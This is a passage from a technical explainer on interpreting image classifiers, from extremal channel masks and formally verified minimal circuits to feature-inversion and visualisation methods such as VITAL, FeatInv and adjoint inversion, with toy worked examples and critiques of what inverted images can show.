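Gradient steps also can't guarantee the best mask at a given size. There are about 8 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 channels out of 528, and the method follows a single path through them for each size. Suppose the search may keep one channel in the toy classifier, and c1, c2 and c3 all start with a mask value of 1. The sort puts one of them last by an arbitrary rule. If it picks c3, a strong penalty holds c3 at 1 and pushes c1 and c2 towards 0 together. The zebra logit ends at 1, so one channel wrongly appears not to be enough. Running the search from several starting points would show how often such failures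 occur, but Fong and colleagues report no repeated runs for channels.

*ApproxBrain* (2026) describes the same limits for models based on the wiring of animal nervous systems. It presents its set sizes as the best found and does not claim that they are minimal. The same wording would suit the channel counts.

Adapting the method from pixels to channels introduces another weakness. Fong and Vedaldi had found that an unrestricted search over pixels tends to produce odd masks that exploit the network's sensitivity to small, unnatural changes, so the 2019 pixel method allows only smooth masks. Channels have no natural neighbours across which a mask could vary smoothly, and the channel objective has no comparable restriction. The search can therefore select any combination that raises the logit, including one whose effect depends on the unusual absence of 503 other channels.

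### From single images to classes

Each mask is computed for one image, so to find channels that matter for a whole class, Fong and colleagues computed extremal masks for every image in the ImageNet validation set and averaged them within each class. The channel with the highest average, which is the one the search kept most often, was channel 466 for chickadees and channel 124 for African elephants.

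They displayed each channel next to photographs and an image produced by feature inversion, and described the inversions as highly class-specific. A layer this deep could plausibly have a channel for elephants. But the procedure selects the channel with the highest average in one class without checking that channel's average in other classes, so a channel that helps with many animals could rank first for several of them.

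Duplicates also distort the average. If the search keeps c1 for half of the zebra images and c2 for the other half, each averages 0.5, and a less important channel kept for 60% of the images ranks above both. Images also contribute unequally, since one that needs 100 channels adds to 100 averages and one that needs a single channel adds to only one. Ablating channel 466 and measuring the accuracy on chickadees, as Zhou and colleagues did for their bed channel, would have been a more direct test.

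The paper's quantitative evidence concerns masks over pixels, while its evidence for channels consists of counts, curves and pictures. In one test, the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on the named object. The pixel masks scored 88.0% with VGG-16 on a standard set of photographs, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM, a popular gradient method. The pixel masks also changed markedly, as they should, when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. The pointing game can't be used to check whether the search found the right channels, because a channel has no single location in the image. The researchers could have adapted the randomisation test to channels, but they ran it only on pixel masks.

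Fong and colleagues go further in the abstract on the conference website, where they write that the consistency with which images of a class rely on the same channel "correlates well with class accuracy". This should not count as a result, because neither the paper nor its supplement defines such a measure of consistency or gives a correlation, and the abstract in the paper itself omits the claim. Such a correlation would be interesting because it would tie the masks to something measured independently.

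### Degrees of minimality

Later researchers have tried to prove properties of small sets instead of only searching for them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) study circuits, which are components selected from across a whole network (convolutional filters, in most of their vision models). They distinguish four degrees of minimality, using a small network that computes with exclusive-or, an operation that returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

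The network has inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component v1 equals x₂, v2 and v3 both equal x₁, v4 and v5 both equal the exclusive-or of the two inputs, and v6 is always 0. v2 and v3 cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the output is x₂. A set of components is sufficient here if it always gives the same output as the full network.

| Degree | Condition, besides sufficiency | Example |
|---|---|---|
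| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular component breaks it | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | v1, v2 and v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v2 and v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no sufficient set is smaller | v1 |

The set of v1, v2 and v3 looks minimal if you remove one component at a time, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is sufficient. An extremal channel mask would be cardinally minimal if its search were perfect and covered every size. In practice, it has none of these four guarantees.

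A common alternative is to start with the full network and go through the components once, removing each one if the score stays high enough without it. The toy classifier shows why one pass may not be enough. Suppose the zebra logit must stay at 3 or above and we try c1, c2, c3 and c4 in that order. We can remove c1. We can't then remove c2, which would lower the logit to −1, or c3, which would lower it to 2. Removing c4 raises the logit to 5. The pass ends with both c2 and c3, although c2 alone gives 4, because we needed c3 only while c4 was present.

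If the pass is repeated until no single removal succeeds, the result is guaranteed to be locally minimal, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. For 528 channels, that could mean almost 140,000 tests. A binary search needs about ten tests but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

### Proofs over all replacement values

The pass went wrong because adding a channel to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. Channel c2 alone keeps the zebra logit at 3 or above, but c2 and c4 together don't. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding channels never makes a sufficient set insufficient, and they prove that a single pass with a monotonic test ends at a subset-minimal set.

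A stricter test can be monotonic. Suppose the zebra logit must stay at 3 or above whatever values from 0 to 1 the removed channels take. Keeping only c1 now fails, because the logit drops to 2 when c3 is 0 and c4 is 1. Keeping c1 and c3 passes, since the logit can't fall below 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. Adding c2 or c4 can't make this set fail, because the test has already covered their actual values. Hadad and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It requires the set to work throughout a region of inputs and for all replacement values that the network produces on a region at least as large, including combinations of values from different inputs.

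No finite number of trials can establish this, so they use a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. A circuit fails if its logits are too far above or below those of the full network.

For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, an ordinary search with zeros as replacement values found circuits of 16.5 filters on average. 46.5% of these circuits stayed close to the full network throughout a small region around the tested images. Circuits found with the verifier averaged 19.2 filters, and all of them met this condition. The search with the verifier took about 50 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary search took a quarter of a second. On a set of traffic signs, 27.6% of the ordinary circuits met the condition, though they were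 almost as large as the verified ones.

Another experiment kept the images fixed and varied the replacement values. In the CIFAR-10 network, 46.4% of the circuits found with zeros and 33.3% of those found with means stayed close to the full network over the whole range of replacement values. Circuits verified for the whole range had 65.6 filters, about as many as those found with zeros (65.1) or means (64.1). The dispute over whether to use zero or the mean matters less for verified circuits, because they work with any replacement value in the range. These results make it doubtful that GoogLeNet's extremal masks, which only had to work with zeros on one image, would work with other replacement values.

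### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Even with a monotonic test, a subset-minimal set may not be the smallest, since another one elsewhere in the network can have fewer channels. Hadad and colleagues search for the smallest set using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal leaves no sufficient set. For the zebra prediction with zeros as replacement values, c4 is one blocking set, and c1 and c2 together are another. Any sufficient set must contain at least one member of each. The smallest sets that do so are c1 with c4 and c2 with c4, the same two found earlier.

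Each successful deletion identifies a blocking set, and a sufficient set must include at least one channel from every blocking set. If an experimenter has found only some of the blocking sets, the smallest set with a channel from each of those may not be sufficient, but no sufficient set can be smaller. Any sufficient set of that size is therefore as small as possible.

Finding a smallest set that touches every member of a collection is called the minimum hitting set problem. It is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, although modern solvers often handle practical cases. Listing the blocking sets can take even longer. Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three components, and in some runs their circuits matched the resulting lower bound, which proves that those circuits were as small as possible. Testing all triples of channels at inception4d would require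 more than 24 million verifications, each on a much larger network than those in their experiments. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

### Sets that stay the same when the images change

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker property for full-sized networks, namely that the channels its method keeps would still be kept if the experimenter had used a slightly different set of images of the class. The method runs an existing way of selecting channels on 1,000 random subsets of the images, each omitting any given image with 60% probability. It keeps a channel only if the probability of its being selected is above 95%. With these settings, and with 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing one image can't change the decision on a certified channel. The guarantee doesn't show that the set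 is sufficient or minimal.

Anani and colleagues tested sufficiency separately. In a ResNet-101, they zeroed every channel outside the set at each residual block and measured accuracy on images of the set's own class. Over 100 ImageNet classes, the full network scored 78%. The best ordinary sets kept 70% of the channels and scored 83%, while the best certified sets kept about a third and scored 95%. As the sets grew, accuracy rose and then fell, which they attribute to competing or misleading features entering the set. Similarly, restoring c4 in the toy classifier lowers the zebra logit.

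The high scores could also arise because removing the channels that support other classes biases the network towards the set's own class. All the test images belong to that class, so a network that always predicted "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The results on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, strengthen this suspicion, since the full network scored 7% and the certified sets 94%. Testing the same sets on images of other classes and counting the false positives would show whether the certified channels represent the class better or only make the network more likely to predict it.

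## How feature inversion turns activations into images

The channel mask for the Leonberg photograph is a list of numbers that picks out 25 of inception4d's 528 channels, but a reader can't tell from it whether those channels encode fur, a muzzle or a patch of background. Feature inversion can help by searching for an image whose activations at a chosen layer match, or align with, a given activation tensor. If the tensor comes from a photograph, the resulting image shows what one can recover of that photograph from the layer alone.

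Activation maximisation also generates images, but it drives a chosen channel as high as possible instead of matching a source image. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) list other targets, such as a single activation at one position or a class logit. They got better-looking class images from logits than from softmax probabilities, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a probability is to suppress the other classes.

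Dataset examples are real images that activate a channel strongly. They show variety, but they also contain things that often appear alongside what the channel detects. An image optimised to activate the channel helps separate what it detects from what accompanies it, but usually shows only one case. For one GoogLeNet channel, Olah and colleagues first got an image that suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the channel turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. A spoon with a similar colour and texture also activated it.

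A heatmap colours the photograph by importance, so it shows where the evidence is but not what the network detected there. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) points out that a heatmap adds up all the channels at each position, which hides each channel's contribution. The paper represents channels with images rather than words, partly because words are too coarse. For example, GoogLeNet has several channels for floppy ears, and they seem to differ in how long and how droopy the ears are.

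### Matching the activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated inversion as a search for the image x with the lowest value of

E(x) = ‖Φₗ(x) − Φₗ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φₗ(x₀)‖² + A × R(x) + B × V(x)

Here x₀ is the original photograph, and Φₗ is the network up to the chosen layer. The first term is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, divided by the squared size of the target activations. It is zero when the two sets match exactly.

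The other two terms form the image prior, which keeps the result looking natural. Many images have nearly the same activations, and most of them look like noise. R(x) adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from the average, so it hardly affects ordinary values but strongly penalises extreme ones. V(x) penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

V(x) = sum over pixels of (d₁² + d₂²)^(β/2)

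d₁ and d₂ are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. With β = 1, this is the usual total variation penalty, and a jump of 10 between two neighbours adds the same penalty as two steps of 5. Pooling layers keep only some of the values they receive, and with this penalty the search produced isolated spikes at the sampled places. With β = 2, the jump adds a penalty of 100 and the two steps add 50 together, which favours gradual changes. This removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

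The search works as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network up to the chosen layer and calculate E.
3. Work backwards through the network to find how E would change if each pixel changed slightly.
4. Update a running step, v ← 0.9 × v − η × gradient, where η is the learning rate, and add v to the image.
5. Repeat this for a few hundred iterations, then reduce η tenfold and continue until E settles.

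Feature inversion changes the image's pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. Starting from different noise can produce a different image with almost the same activations. Comparing several such images shows which differences have little effect on the layer's activations.

### What each layer retains

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet on 100 ImageNet validation images. They measured the error as the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the original's, expressed as a percentage of the average distance between different test images.

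| Layer | Average error | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | almost the original photograph |
| Third convolution | 14.4% | photographic, but fuzzier |
| Fifth convolution | 25.7% | still recognisable as the photograph, fuzzier again |
| First fully connected layer | 18.6% | similar parts in a different arrangement |
| Last layer (1,000 logits) | 8.5% | some visual elements of the original |

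Inverting the deepest layers' activations for a photograph of a flamingo produced images containing several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. These layers evidently retain what is in the picture better than where it is.

The last layer has the lowest error, although its reconstructions look least like the photographs. The error measures differences between activations, not pixels, and many different images can produce nearly the same 1,000 logits. The results also depend on the prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi made the smoothness penalty 100 times stronger for the deepest layers than for the first ones, and chose its strength partly by eye. With the weaker penalty, the last layer's error fell to 5.3%. They report that considerably weaker penalties still matched the activations accurately but produced images that barely resembled natural ones.

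"Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them" also inverts subsets of channels. The first few layers of the network it studies consist of two groups of channels with no connections between them. Images reconstructed from one group contained mostly coarse colour, while those from the other contained mostly fine detail in brightness. Nobody had designed the groups to differ in this way.

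### Aligning with the activations

Fong and colleagues inverted their channel masks with a different objective, for which they refer to Olah and colleagues. They looked for

I* = the image I that maximises (m ⊗ Φₗ(x)) · Φₗ(I)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies each activation in the masked tensor by the corresponding activation of the new image and adds the results. If the masked tensor has only two activations, 3 and 1, the dot product is three times the new image's first activation plus its second.

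| Activations of the new image | Dot product with (3, 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 10 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | 18 | 10 |
| (6, 2) | 20 | 10 |

The squared error is lowest for the exact match, but the dot product is higher for (6, 0), which has no activation in the second channel. Each unit of activation adds 3 to the dot product in the first channel and only 1 in the second. If an image can't contain both features at full strength, the search tends to favour the strong channel and drop the weak one.

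The two objectives are closely related. For a target t and new activations a,

‖a − t‖² = ‖a‖² − 2 × (a · t) + ‖t‖²

Since t is fixed, minimising the squared error amounts to maximising the dot product minus a penalty on the size of the activations. The dot product alone has no such penalty, so doubling every activation doubles it. A search that maximises the dot product alone therefore never reaches a match at which it should stop, and the image prior and the number of steps limit how exaggerated the features become.

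The objectives also treat ablated channels differently. If the mask removes the second channel, the target becomes (3, 0). An image with activations (3, 0) and one with (3, 5) both have a dot product of 9 with this target, but their squared errors are 0 and 25. Minimising the squared error therefore favours an image in which the removed channel has zero activation, while the dot product doesn't constrain that channel, so its features may still appear in the image. Calculating the squared error over only the kept channels would also leave the removed channel unconstrained, but would still require the kept ones to match the target.

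If the target has the same positive value everywhere in one channel and zeros in every other channel, maximising the dot product is the same as activation maximisation for that channel. The pictures that Fong and colleagues call inversions of single channels, such as channel 466 for chickadees, may have been made this way. They selected those channels from averages over a whole class, so there was no obvious source image to match.

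### Inverting the full and the masked tensor

To find out what a mask preserves, Fong and colleagues inverted both the full inception4d activation tensor for each photograph and the same tensor multiplied by the extremal channel mask. They displayed the two resulting images side by side.

Suppose inverting the full tensor produces an image with a dog's face, its legs and some grass, while inverting the masked tensor produces only the face. One would conclude that the kept channels encode the face, and that the legs and grass depended on channels the mask removed. A heatmap could also mark the face, but the inversion may show which aspects of it remain, such as fur texture or muzzle shape.

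The published examples have a third picture, the photograph overlaid with a heatmap. Its value at each position is

v = sum over channels of mₖ × Φₖ(x)

where mₖ is the mask value of channel k and Φₖ(x) is its activation at that position. The heatmap shows where the kept channels are active, and the pair of inversions is meant to show what they encode there.

The supplement contains 40 more of these examples. Fong and colleagues highlight the pictures of snakes, a crib, a harvester, porcupines, a baseball player, an abacus and a rain barrel, but they don't explain what the comparison shows in any of them. They also don't measure how much the two inversions differ, so readers have to judge each pair by eye.

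### Guided feature inversion

An ordinary inversion can contain shapes that were never in the photograph. Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, prevented this by allowing only blends of the photograph x with a blurred copy p:

blend = m × x + (1 − m) × p

The mask m has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, so the search decides which parts of the photograph to keep sharp. To avoid scattered, noisy masks, they built m from the network's own channels:

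m = sum over channels of ωₖ × Φₖ(x), with every ωₖ at least 0

The method rescales the weighted sum of a layer's channels to lie between 0 and 1, then enlarges it to the size of the photograph. For VGG-19, it uses a layer with 512 channels of 14 by 14 values, so the search adjusts 512 weights instead of 50,176 pixel values.

The method has two stages. The first looks for weights that make the blend's activations match the photograph's at a late pooling layer, with a penalty on the sum of the weights. The second starts from these weights and brings in a class c. It minimises

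−P(c | blend) + λ × P(c | complement) + δ × sum of ωₖ

P is the softmax probability. The complement swaps the sharp and blurred regions of the first blend. This stage therefore looks for parts of the photograph that support the class when sharp and lower its probability when blurred.

Du and colleagues tried this on a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, which VGG-19 classified as an African elephant with 95.3% confidence and as a zebra with 0.2%. The first stage highlighted both animals. After the second stage, the mask for "African elephant" covered only the elephant, particularly its head and ears, and the mask for "zebra" covered the zebra's body.

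After the first stage, the sharp regions of the picture are those needed to reproduce the layer's activations, whether or not they relate to a class. The second stage no longer compares activations and takes only its starting weights from inversion, so the final picture is closer to a pixel mask found with the hybrid objective than to an inversion. A high weight ωₖ means that the channel's activations help outline a useful region. The weights aren't a channel mask, because the network still computes all its channels from the blended image and the method never tests removing one.

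On ImageNet's validation set, boxes drawn around the highlighted regions missed the labelled object in 38.2% of cases, compared with 41.7% for a plain gradient method and 36.9% for a method that trains a separate masking network. This suggests that the masks find objects, but an object's location is only indirect evidence of what the network uses. In another test, a small perturbation changed the prediction from "trailer truck" to "container ship". The method still highlighted the truck when the researchers chose "trailer truck" as the class. They regard this as robustness, but it also means, as with the zebra, that the method can highlight a convincing region for a class the network doesn't predict.

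### From smoothness to random transformations

Du and colleagues avoided unnatural images by reusing the photograph. A search that creates its own pixels needs an image prior. Without one, Olah and colleagues got images full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activated the network. They suspect that strided convolutions (which skip positions) and pooling are partly responsible, because both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

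The simplest priors penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, or blur the image after every step. Both suppress real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which preserves edges while smoothing, reduces this problem slightly.

Fourier parameterisation represents the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and the search adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. Natural images have most of their energy in the coarse waves, so the method rescales the waves to give them equal energy. This makes coarse structure easier to change and fine noise slower to build up. The method also separates the colours into components that vary independently in natural images. The best possible image stays the same, but the search takes a different path, so it may settle on a better image when there are many it could settle on.

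Random transformations reduce noise by shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step. A noise pattern that activates a channel only when its pixels line up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect, while an ear shifted by two pixels is still recognisable. Olah and colleagues found that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on fine detail.

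On larger and newer networks, these methods often produce repetitive patterns that people find hard to recognise. MACO, a 2023 method, restricts the Fourier approach further by fixing the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and adjusting only the waves' positions. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that MACO's images were still repetitive, and they replaced the aim of maximising activation.

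### Matching the activations of real images

VITAL produces an image for a class or a channel, so it is strictly feature visualisation rather than inversion. Given a set of reference images, such as photographs of the class, it searches for an image whose activations in each channel of several layers are distributed similarly to those of the reference images.

Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations on the new image are 0, 5, 1 and 0. The program sorts them into 0, 0, 1, 5. It sorts the activations of each reference image in the same way and averages the sorted lists rank by rank, giving, say, 0, 0, 2, 4. The mean squared difference between the two lists is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Sorting discards the positions, so the new image doesn't have to copy the layout of any reference image. If the new image repeats a pattern everywhere and the channel's activations are 5, 5,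 5 and 5, the difference rises to 15. VITAL therefore penalises this repetition, which activation maximisation would reward.

A channel for animal ears may often be active at the same time as one for grass. To keep grass out of the ear channel's image, VITAL can multiply each activation by its relevance to the target before matching the distributions. It calculates relevance much as concept relevance propagation does, but starts from the target's activation instead of a class score.

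Görgün and colleagues generated images of ImageNet classes for five networks and tested whether the network itself, and CLIP, recognised the class. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | ResNet-50 recognises the class | CLIP recognises the class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameterisation | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
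| Real photographs | not given | 69.1% |

DeepInversion, an earlier method for picturing classes, also uses statistics of the network's activations. It scored perfectly on ResNet-50 but much lower with CLIP, which shows why a second model is useful. The network that guided the search can recognise an image that another model does not. VITAL also did well on a large vision transformer, which recognised 89.6% of its images, while CLIP recognised 56.0%. The corresponding figures for MACO were 24.9% and 17.5%.

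In a study, 58 participants rated VITAL's images as better matches for class names than the other methods' images. For single channels, they rated VITAL's images as closer than MACO's to real image patches. When they described class images without being given the class name, their descriptions of VITAL's images were closest to the correct class.

These results are strong evidence that the images are legible, but weaker evidence about what a class logit depends on. The reference photographs already contain the typical features of the class, so an image that reproduces their activations is likely to be recognisable even if the classifier ignores some of those features.

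### Learned decoders

A search takes many passes through the network for every image. One can instead train a decoder, a second network that turns activations back into images in a single pass. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) uses an up-convolutional network, which expands a small grid of activations into a full picture. This decoder recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers of an ImageNet classifier, and even from its predicted class probabilities.

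A decoder that reconstructs images from activations returns one image for each tensor, although many images may produce the same tensor. If three photographs with different backgrounds have the same activations, a decoder trained to minimise squared pixel error will return something close to their average, which may be a blur that resembles none of them.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It can then generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps, and can produce a different sharp image each time. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a diffusion model to invert the last feature map, which is the activation tensor just before the final pooling step.

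The method uses MiniSD, an existing diffusion model that produces images of 256 by 256 pixels, with its weights unchanged. A ControlNet, which is a trained copy of some of the model's blocks, takes an extra input and adds its outputs to those of the original blocks. For ResNet-50, the extra input is a tensor with 2,048 channels, each 7 by 7. The program enlarges each channel to 32 by 32, and a small convolutional network converts the tensor to the 320 channels that the diffusion model uses. The text prompt contains only a request for a high-quality, detailed image and names no object. Training took 45 to 60 hours per classifier on two graphics processors.

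Neukirch and colleagues generated images from the feature maps of 10,000 validation photographs, ran these images through the same classifier, and compared the new feature maps and predictions with the originals. They tested ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and SwinV2 (a vision transformer). The cosine similarity in the table is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The last column is a control in which MiniSD received a class name in its prompt but no feature map.

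| Classifier | Cosine similarity | Same top class as the photograph | Correct top class from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 72% |

The control makes the class agreement less impressive. For ResNet-50, prompting with the class name produced a recognisable example more often than using the feature map did. The two tests differ slightly, because the feature-map test compares the prediction with the network's original prediction, while the prompt test compares it with the class in the prompt. The images' layout and colours are the best evidence that the method recovers more than the class. Reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely resembled the photographs in both. Those from ResNet-50 usually had the right content and composition, but less accurate colours and textures.

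This difference depends on the inverter as well as the classifiers, though the researchers mostly attribute it to the classifiers. ResNet-50 assigned the original top class to 77% of the images generated from SwinV2's feature maps, but to only 63% of those generated from its own. Another experiment shows more directly that the inverter can fail to use information. When the researchers averaged each ResNet-50 channel over its positions before inverting, only 22% of the images kept the top class. Yet ResNet-50 calculates its logits only from these averages, so they contain everything needed for the prediction.

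FeatInv-Viz uses FeatInv for a newer version of the comparison between full and masked tensors. It reduces one component of the feature map to 25% of its strength, then generates images from the original and altered maps with the same random seed, because different seeds would give different images even from the same map. It repeats this with five seeds, measures how much each pixel changes within each pair, and takes the median. For photographs of indigo buntings, Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's feature space into three components. Weakening one changed mainly the sky and background, another mainly the bird's head and breast, and the third mainly the branches and leaves.

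The components are groups of directions that combine many channels, but the same procedure would work for a channel mask. The inverter would need training for each new layer, and it might not invert the altered tensor accurately. Neukirch and colleagues found that weakening a component worked better than strengthening it, possibly because strengthened maps were larger than any in the inverter's training data. They suggest developing a way to detect maps outside the inverter's range. This would be especially useful for an extremal mask, since setting 503 of 528 channels to zero changes the tensor much more than reducing one component to a quarter.

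## What an inverted image can and cannot show

Suppose that inverting the 25 channels kept for the Leonberg photograph produces a dog's muzzle. The image is evidence that these channels encode a muzzle, but it is not evidence that the class score depends on the muzzle, so the image alone does not show that the classifier recognised the Leonberg by that feature.

### Encoding and use

The argument has four steps:

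1. The result of an inversion depends on the target tensor, the front part of the network Φₗ, the image prior and the settings of the search, such as the starting noise.
2. The rest of the network, Φₗ₊, plays no part in this search.
3. If one replaced Φₗ₊ with a function that ignores some of the channels, the same target would still give the same image.
4. An image that looks the same whether or not the classifier uses a channel can't be evidence that it does.

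The same applies to activation maximisation for a single channel. In *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, for example, Reinbold and Westermann (2020) ran their networks only as far as the layer they were studying.

Suppose someone changed the weight of c3 in the toy classifier's zebra logit from 1 to 0. Channel c3 would no longer affect either logit, but its inversion would look exactly the same. An inversion of c4 also could not show that c4 lowers both logits.

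Fong and colleagues' inversions depend on the rest of the network only through the mask, which they found using the class logit. Any claim that the network uses a channel therefore rests on the mask, and a clear image can't make up for a weak mask. If one channel was enough for "banana" only because the logit on that photograph was low to begin with, its inversion might still show something clearly.

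Training shapes all the layers together, so a deep channel that encodes muzzles probably exists because muzzles helped the network classify something. This still leaves open which class the channel helps with, whether it raises or lowers that class's logit, and whether it matters for this photograph. Ranadive and colleagues even regard some class-selective channels as leftovers from early training.

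### Images guided by a class score

Step 2 doesn't hold if the search includes a class score. Du and colleagues' guided inversion maximises a class probability in its second stage, and a search can also start from noise and maximise a logit. Both searches run the whole network, so a different Φₗ₊ could produce a different image.

An inverted image shows something that can raise the score, but something else may have raised it for a particular photograph. Suppose the zebra logit were the larger of two channels' activations, one channel responding to stripes and the other to manes. An image optimised for the logit might contain only stripes, but the score of a photograph in which a fence hid the stripes would come from the mane channel.

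Du and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only parts of the original photograph. But neither kind of search identifies which channels raised the score, so finding them still requires ablation or a channel mask.

### How the inverter affects the image

An inverted image also reflects the method that produced it, which complicates even the claim about encoding. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) claims only that activation maximisation can find a local maximum, because a unit's activation can have many peaks. The experimenter must also choose the learning rate and the number of steps, which can affect the image.

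These choices matter when comparing networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that researchers had tuned most of the settings for one network, GoogLeNet. To compare nine networks, Zimmermann et al. stopped each search according to the relative activation it had reached. They also adjusted the strength of the term that makes the images diverse, so that the images for different networks would activate their units to a comparable degree.

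The image prior can add or remove content. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed priors may introduce outside biases. For example, a strong smoothness penalty could make a channel for fine fur look like one for plain brown patches.

Learned priors have biases of their own. A diffusion model trained mostly on photographs of dogs on grass may draw grass under a dog even when the activations contain no information about the ground. Two newer methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, optimise a diffusion model's prompt instead of pixels. Their images look more natural, but can contain only what the diffusion model can draw. One safeguard is to compare images from several inverters, since a feature that appears in all of them is less likely to come from one prior.

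Even a sharp image can be ambiguous, because an image optimised for one channel usually excites many others. In an example from Reinbold and Westermann, an image of stripes excites a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. They suggest associating an image only with the units that no other image could excite more strongly. The stripes would then represent only the stripe detector, because crosses would excite the cross detector more.

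### Adjoint inversion

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, compared several inverters on the same deep layers. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher and has not gone through peer review. Its own method, adjoint inversion, produces an image for each channel from one photograph:

1. Run the photograph through the classifier, keep one channel's activations and set the rest of the layer to zero.
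2. Send these activations back towards the pixels, as in an ordinary backward pass, by multiplying them by the transposed derivatives of each stage.
3. At each boundary between stages, and again at the pixels, rescale every two-dimensional plane to a standard mean and variance. Then apply a learned scale and offset.
4. Add up the images from all the channels, weighting each by its channel's share of the layer's total activation.

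Training keeps the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts only the scales and offsets, so that the final sum comes as close as possible to the photograph, pixel by pixel. It uses no smoothness penalty or diffusion model.

The table gives the results for ResNet-50's deepest layer on ImageNet. Structural similarity compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images, and is 100 when they are identical. Perceptual distance measures how much the two images differ in the features of another trained network, so lower values are better.

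| Inverter | Structural similarity | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint inversion | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| Learned decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox | 15.9 | 89.3 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 7.5 | 99.0 |
| Backward pass without rescaling | 4.8 | 109.5 |

These differences show how much an inverted image depends on the inverter, so a blurred or distorted inversion is weak evidence that a layer has lost information. Even the ranking of inverters can depend on the resolution at which the images are compared. On enlarged CIFAR-100 pictures, the learned decoder scored 60.3 and adjoint inversion 32.9 when Shu measured similarity at 224 by 224 pixels. At the original 32 by 32, the same outputs scored 27.5 and 44.4, respectively.

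The comparison also favours adjoint inversion because it uses more information about the photograph. It uses derivatives calculated at the photograph, and in a ReLU network these depend on which activations were positive in every earlier layer. Some of the detail in the adjoint images may therefore come from the early layers. The decoder and the search receive only the deep activation tensor.

### Whole scenes in single channels

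In the four convolutional networks that Shu tested, the image from a single deep channel typically showed the whole scene, including object, background and layout. Channels differed in texture, colour and the regions they emphasised. A single shared picture accounted for an average of 77.4% of the energy (the sum of squared values) in the channel images of a bird photograph, and 95.9% for photographs of pets. In randomised controls, the highest figures were 15.2% and 19.7%.

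Shu then used the classifier's weights to combine the channel images:

class image = Σ wᵢ × Vᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the image from channel i and wᵢ is that channel's weight in the class logit. The positively weighted channels together showed the whole scene, as did the negatively weighted ones. Only the sum of the two pictures concentrated on the object. With ConvNeXt-Base and photographs of birds, 42.5% of the energy in each partial picture fell on the bird, compared with 72.2% in the sum. Objects covered about 40% to 55% of the photographs, so the partial pictures emphasised the bird no more than an even spread of energy would.

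This is possible because the shared content cancels. Suppose the positive channels give a value of 10 in the background and 12 on the bird, and the negative channels give −10 and −8. The sum is 0 in the background and 4 on the bird. To describe this in general, Shu divides each channel image into a shared scene B and a remainder δᵢ:

Vᵢ = Cᵢ × B + δᵢ

class image = B × Σ wᵢCᵢ + Σ wᵢδᵢ

If the sum of wᵢCᵢ is close to zero, the shared scene disappears, leaving only the weighted remainders. The pattern didn't hold for a vision transformer, where the full sum emphasised the foreground no more than the partial pictures did.

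The class image depends on how the classifier uses its channels, so it is another exception to step 2. But that information is already in the weights, which you can read without making an image. The image can also misrepresent how much each channel contributes to the logit. In a linear classifier, a channel adds its weight times its average activation to the logit, but the rescaling in adjoint inversion removes most differences in activation strength. For example, if two channels both have a weight of 1 but have average activations of 10 and 0.1, they add 10 and 0.1 to the logit, yet they can contribute about equally to the class image.

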